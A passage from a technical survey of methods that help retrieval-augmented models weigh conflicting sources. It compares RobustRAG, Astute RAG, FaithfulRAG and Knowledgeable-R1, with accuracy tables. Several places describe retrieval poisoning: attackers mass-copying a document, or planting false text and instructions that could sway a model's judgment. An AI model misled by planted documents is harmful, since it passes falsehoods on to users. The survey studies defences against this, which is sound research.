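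*PRA-RAG* (2026) draws several sets of three documents from eight instead of separating the documents completely. In its default test, one of the eight is false, so 62.5% of the possible sets exclude it. With two false documents, only 36% of sets exclude both. Larger sets give the model more information, but each false document appears in a larger share of them.

Agreement also counts for less when documents share an origin. Suppose there are two candidate answers and each document is right 70% of the time. Each independent document that supports an answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3. Two such documents multiply the odds by 5.4 and three by 12.7, so a model that is 90% sure of the other answer (odds of 9) should keep it when two documents contradict it and switch when three do. Three copies of one press release still multiply the odds by only 2.3. An attacker can easily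 produce copies, which is why Jin and colleagues' defense removes groups of near-identical documents.

### Writing out what the model remembers

RobustRAG uses the model's memory very little, so it can't recover when most documents are bad. *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds the model's memory as another document. The team first measured how often each source is right, using about 1,000 questions with ten Google results each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question with and without the results, and exactly one of the two answers was right on 19.2% of the questions. In these conflicts, the answer using the search results was right 52.6% of the time and the answer from memory 47.4%, so always following one source would give the wrong answer in about half of them.

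Astute RAG first asks the model to write a passage from memory, or none if it has no reliable information. The model then groups passages that agree with each other, with each passage marked as memory or search result, and discards irrelevant ones. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and picks one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists what the model weighs at this step: the kind of source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and its own confidence.

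In one example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model wrote a passage from memory that named Zachary Levi. It then put four search results that named Jason Lee in one group, and its own passage and one result that seemed to support it in another. It gave Lee 95% confidence and Levi 25%, and correctly answered Lee.

Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of conflicts. The table gives overall accuracy on the full set of questions.

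| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-Nemo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 54.5 | 51.3 | 40.2 |
| Search results in the prompt | 55.5 | 53.7 | 48.3 |
| Search results and a passage from memory, not compared | 53.6 | 54.7 | 48.7 |
| RobustRAG | 56.5 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 | 51.3 |

Gemini scored low under RobustRAG because it often refused to answer. Adding a passage from memory did little by itself, so the gain must come from having the model compare the groups. Removing the marks for memory and search results lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%. For the small Mistral model, a simpler method that switches between using and ignoring documents did as well (51.2%), and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a capable model.

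When all five passages for a question were unhelpful, Astute RAG scored close to the model without retrieval, while ordinary retrieval scored more than 50 points below the model without retrieval. Astute RAG also stayed ahead when most results contained the answer. The bad passages came from search and from a benchmark of noisy documents, so the tests don't show how the method handles false text written to mislead it. The model's memory also isn't fully independent of the web, since the model learned from much of the same text. A common misconception can appear in both and look like confirmation.

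Counting the model's memory as an extra vote in a plain vote would also be risky. In the Argentina example with two planted documents, a model that remembers "three" turns the worst case from a tie into a 3–2 win. But in the example with one outdated article, a model whose memory stops before 2022 adds a vote for "two", and the right answer loses.

*FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) also has the model write out what it remembers, but uses this to make the model follow the document more accurately. The model lists what it would need to know to answer, writes a short text from memory and extracts single facts from it. Software then finds the parts of the document closest in meaning to those facts, since any contradiction would be there. The model drafts an answer from these parts, judges whether they are enough, and adds more of the document if not.

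An analysis of errors on altered passages motivated this design. Each cell below gives the share of answers that came from memory, then the share that took the wrong information from the passage.

| Method | MuSiQue | *SQuAD* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.6 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 7.1 |
| Prompts that stress the context | 9.0 / 6.4 | 9.0 / 14.1 |
| Decoding that favors the context | 7.3 / 14.3 | 9.0 / 16.4 |

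Methods that change decoding reduced errors caused by memory but added even more misreadings, so the total error rate rose from 18.8% to 21.6% on MuSiQue and from 23.5% to 25.4% on SQuAD. Suppressing memory evidently removes something the model needs to read the context accurately.

With Llama 3.1 8B, FaithfulRAG raised accuracy on the altered SQuAD passages from 69.5% to 86.3%, compared with 71.2% for CAD. The gains were smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored slightly lower on MuSiQue with FaithfulRAG (78.0%) than with CAD (78.6%). Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier methods for making models accept claims uncritically. But these tests count the altered passage's answer as correct, so a model that rejected a false passage would lose points.

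### Training a model to know when to trust itself

A model's confidence could serve as an estimate of b. Decoding methods that compare confidence with and without the document fail when a false passage makes the model more certain, and so does Jiang and colleagues' gate. The model's confidence before it reads the document is a cleaner signal, and there is some evidence that it affects behavior. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, once a model had given its own answer, its odds of accepting a false claim fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, with each 2.7-fold increase in the page views of the question's subject.

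However, a model that has seen a subject often can still be wrong about it. He also counted how often editors had changed each subject's Wikidata entry, as a rough guide to whether sources agree on the facts, but the count predicted nothing. Most of his questions were about fixed facts, such as who directed a film. For a fact that changes, such as who is prime minister, heavy exposure could make a model very sure of an outdated answer.

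Reinforcement learning can reward the choice of source directly. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* introduced Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to answer from memory when it sees only the question, to use the passage when it helps, and to give the answer it would have given from memory when the passage is misleading. The last two cases start from the same kind of prompt, so the model has to judge whether to rely on the passage.

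The separate training for memory addresses a problem with GRPO, the method described earlier that compares several sampled answers. Suppose a model still answers "Washington" 2% of the time after reading a passage that names John Adams as the first president. Only 15% of groups of eight samples would include "Washington". In the rest, every answer is wrong and earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Knowledgeable-R1 takes answers the model gives without the passage and treats them as possible answers to the prompt that includes it, so "Washington" can be rewarded.

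This teaches a model to choose a source, but not to say how sure it is. A reward for calibration could have the model state a probability q, then give it 1 − (1 − q)² when its answer is right and 1 − q² when it is wrong. Its expected reward would be highest when q equals its true chance of being right. These probabilities could be compared with r, whereas a learned preference for one source depends on how reliable the training passages were. Despite the gains described earlier, Knowledgeable-R1 still answered fewer than half of the questions correctly when the context was wrong.

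### Telling the user that the sources disagree

When b and r are close or unknown, the model can report both answers and let the user decide. Neeman and colleagues' two-answer model did this for every question, though its remembered answer was often influenced by the passage. Reporting both answers only when they conflict is harder. In Sun and colleagues' tests, five open models almost never gave exactly the right pair of answers when a plausible passage contradicted their memory. The nine models in Mo and colleagues' tests rarely expressed doubt about trials of mustard gas.

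Noticing a conflict and answering well despite it are separate skills. *Toward Robust RALMs* (2024) tests the first with a prompt that asks whether the retrieved documents conflict, and the second with an ordinary prompt that just asks the question. A model that can detect a conflict when asked may still not mention it in an ordinary reply. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) relied on human annotators to build its collection of conflicting sources. *ConflictScore* (2026) compares reports that models write under a plain instruction with those they write when asked to hedge and acknowledge different viewpoints.

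Many benchmarks discourage replies that mention a disagreement. *ConflictScore* also includes a test in which the model must answer with a single letter, which leaves no room to mention one. Exact match rejects any reply that gives two answers. Training can discourage such replies too. At least 30% of Llama3-8B's replies to altered Natural Questions passages contained both the false answer and the true one before Context-DPO training, and at most 8.5% did afterward. Some of those double answers were probably muddled rather than helpful.

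Warnings can also be too frequent to help. On Wang and colleagues' questions, a model that flagged every conflict between its context and its memory would flag at least one question in five. In almost half of the conflicts where one source was right, that source would be the model's memory. A useful warning would therefore also say why the sources might differ, for example by giving the date of an article.

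### Methods tested on good and bad documents

A fair test measures whether a method keeps the benefit of good documents as well as whether it resists bad ones.

| Method | Information it uses | Good documents | Bad documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on credibility labels | labels | yes, mixed with irrelevant ones | fakes with accurate labels |
| CrAM | labels | only alongside a false one | one to three false among four good |
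| RobustRAG | agreement | yes | planted falsehoods and instructions |
| Astute RAG | agreement, memory, confidence | yes | unhelpful search results |
| FaithfulRAG | memory | altered passages count as correct | not tested for resistance |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | memory, through training | yes | altered passages |

Astute RAG combines the most kinds of information, and RobustRAG has the strongest evidence against deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues compared the two on ordinary search results and on passages that were all unhelpful, and Astute RAG did better both times. It might lose that advantage if an attacker planted a document, because its model reads all the passages together before it chooses, so false text can influence its judgment. A model could combine the two designs by answering from each document separately and then weighing those answers against its memory. None of these papers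 tests that combination, with or without reliability labels that an attacker can forge.
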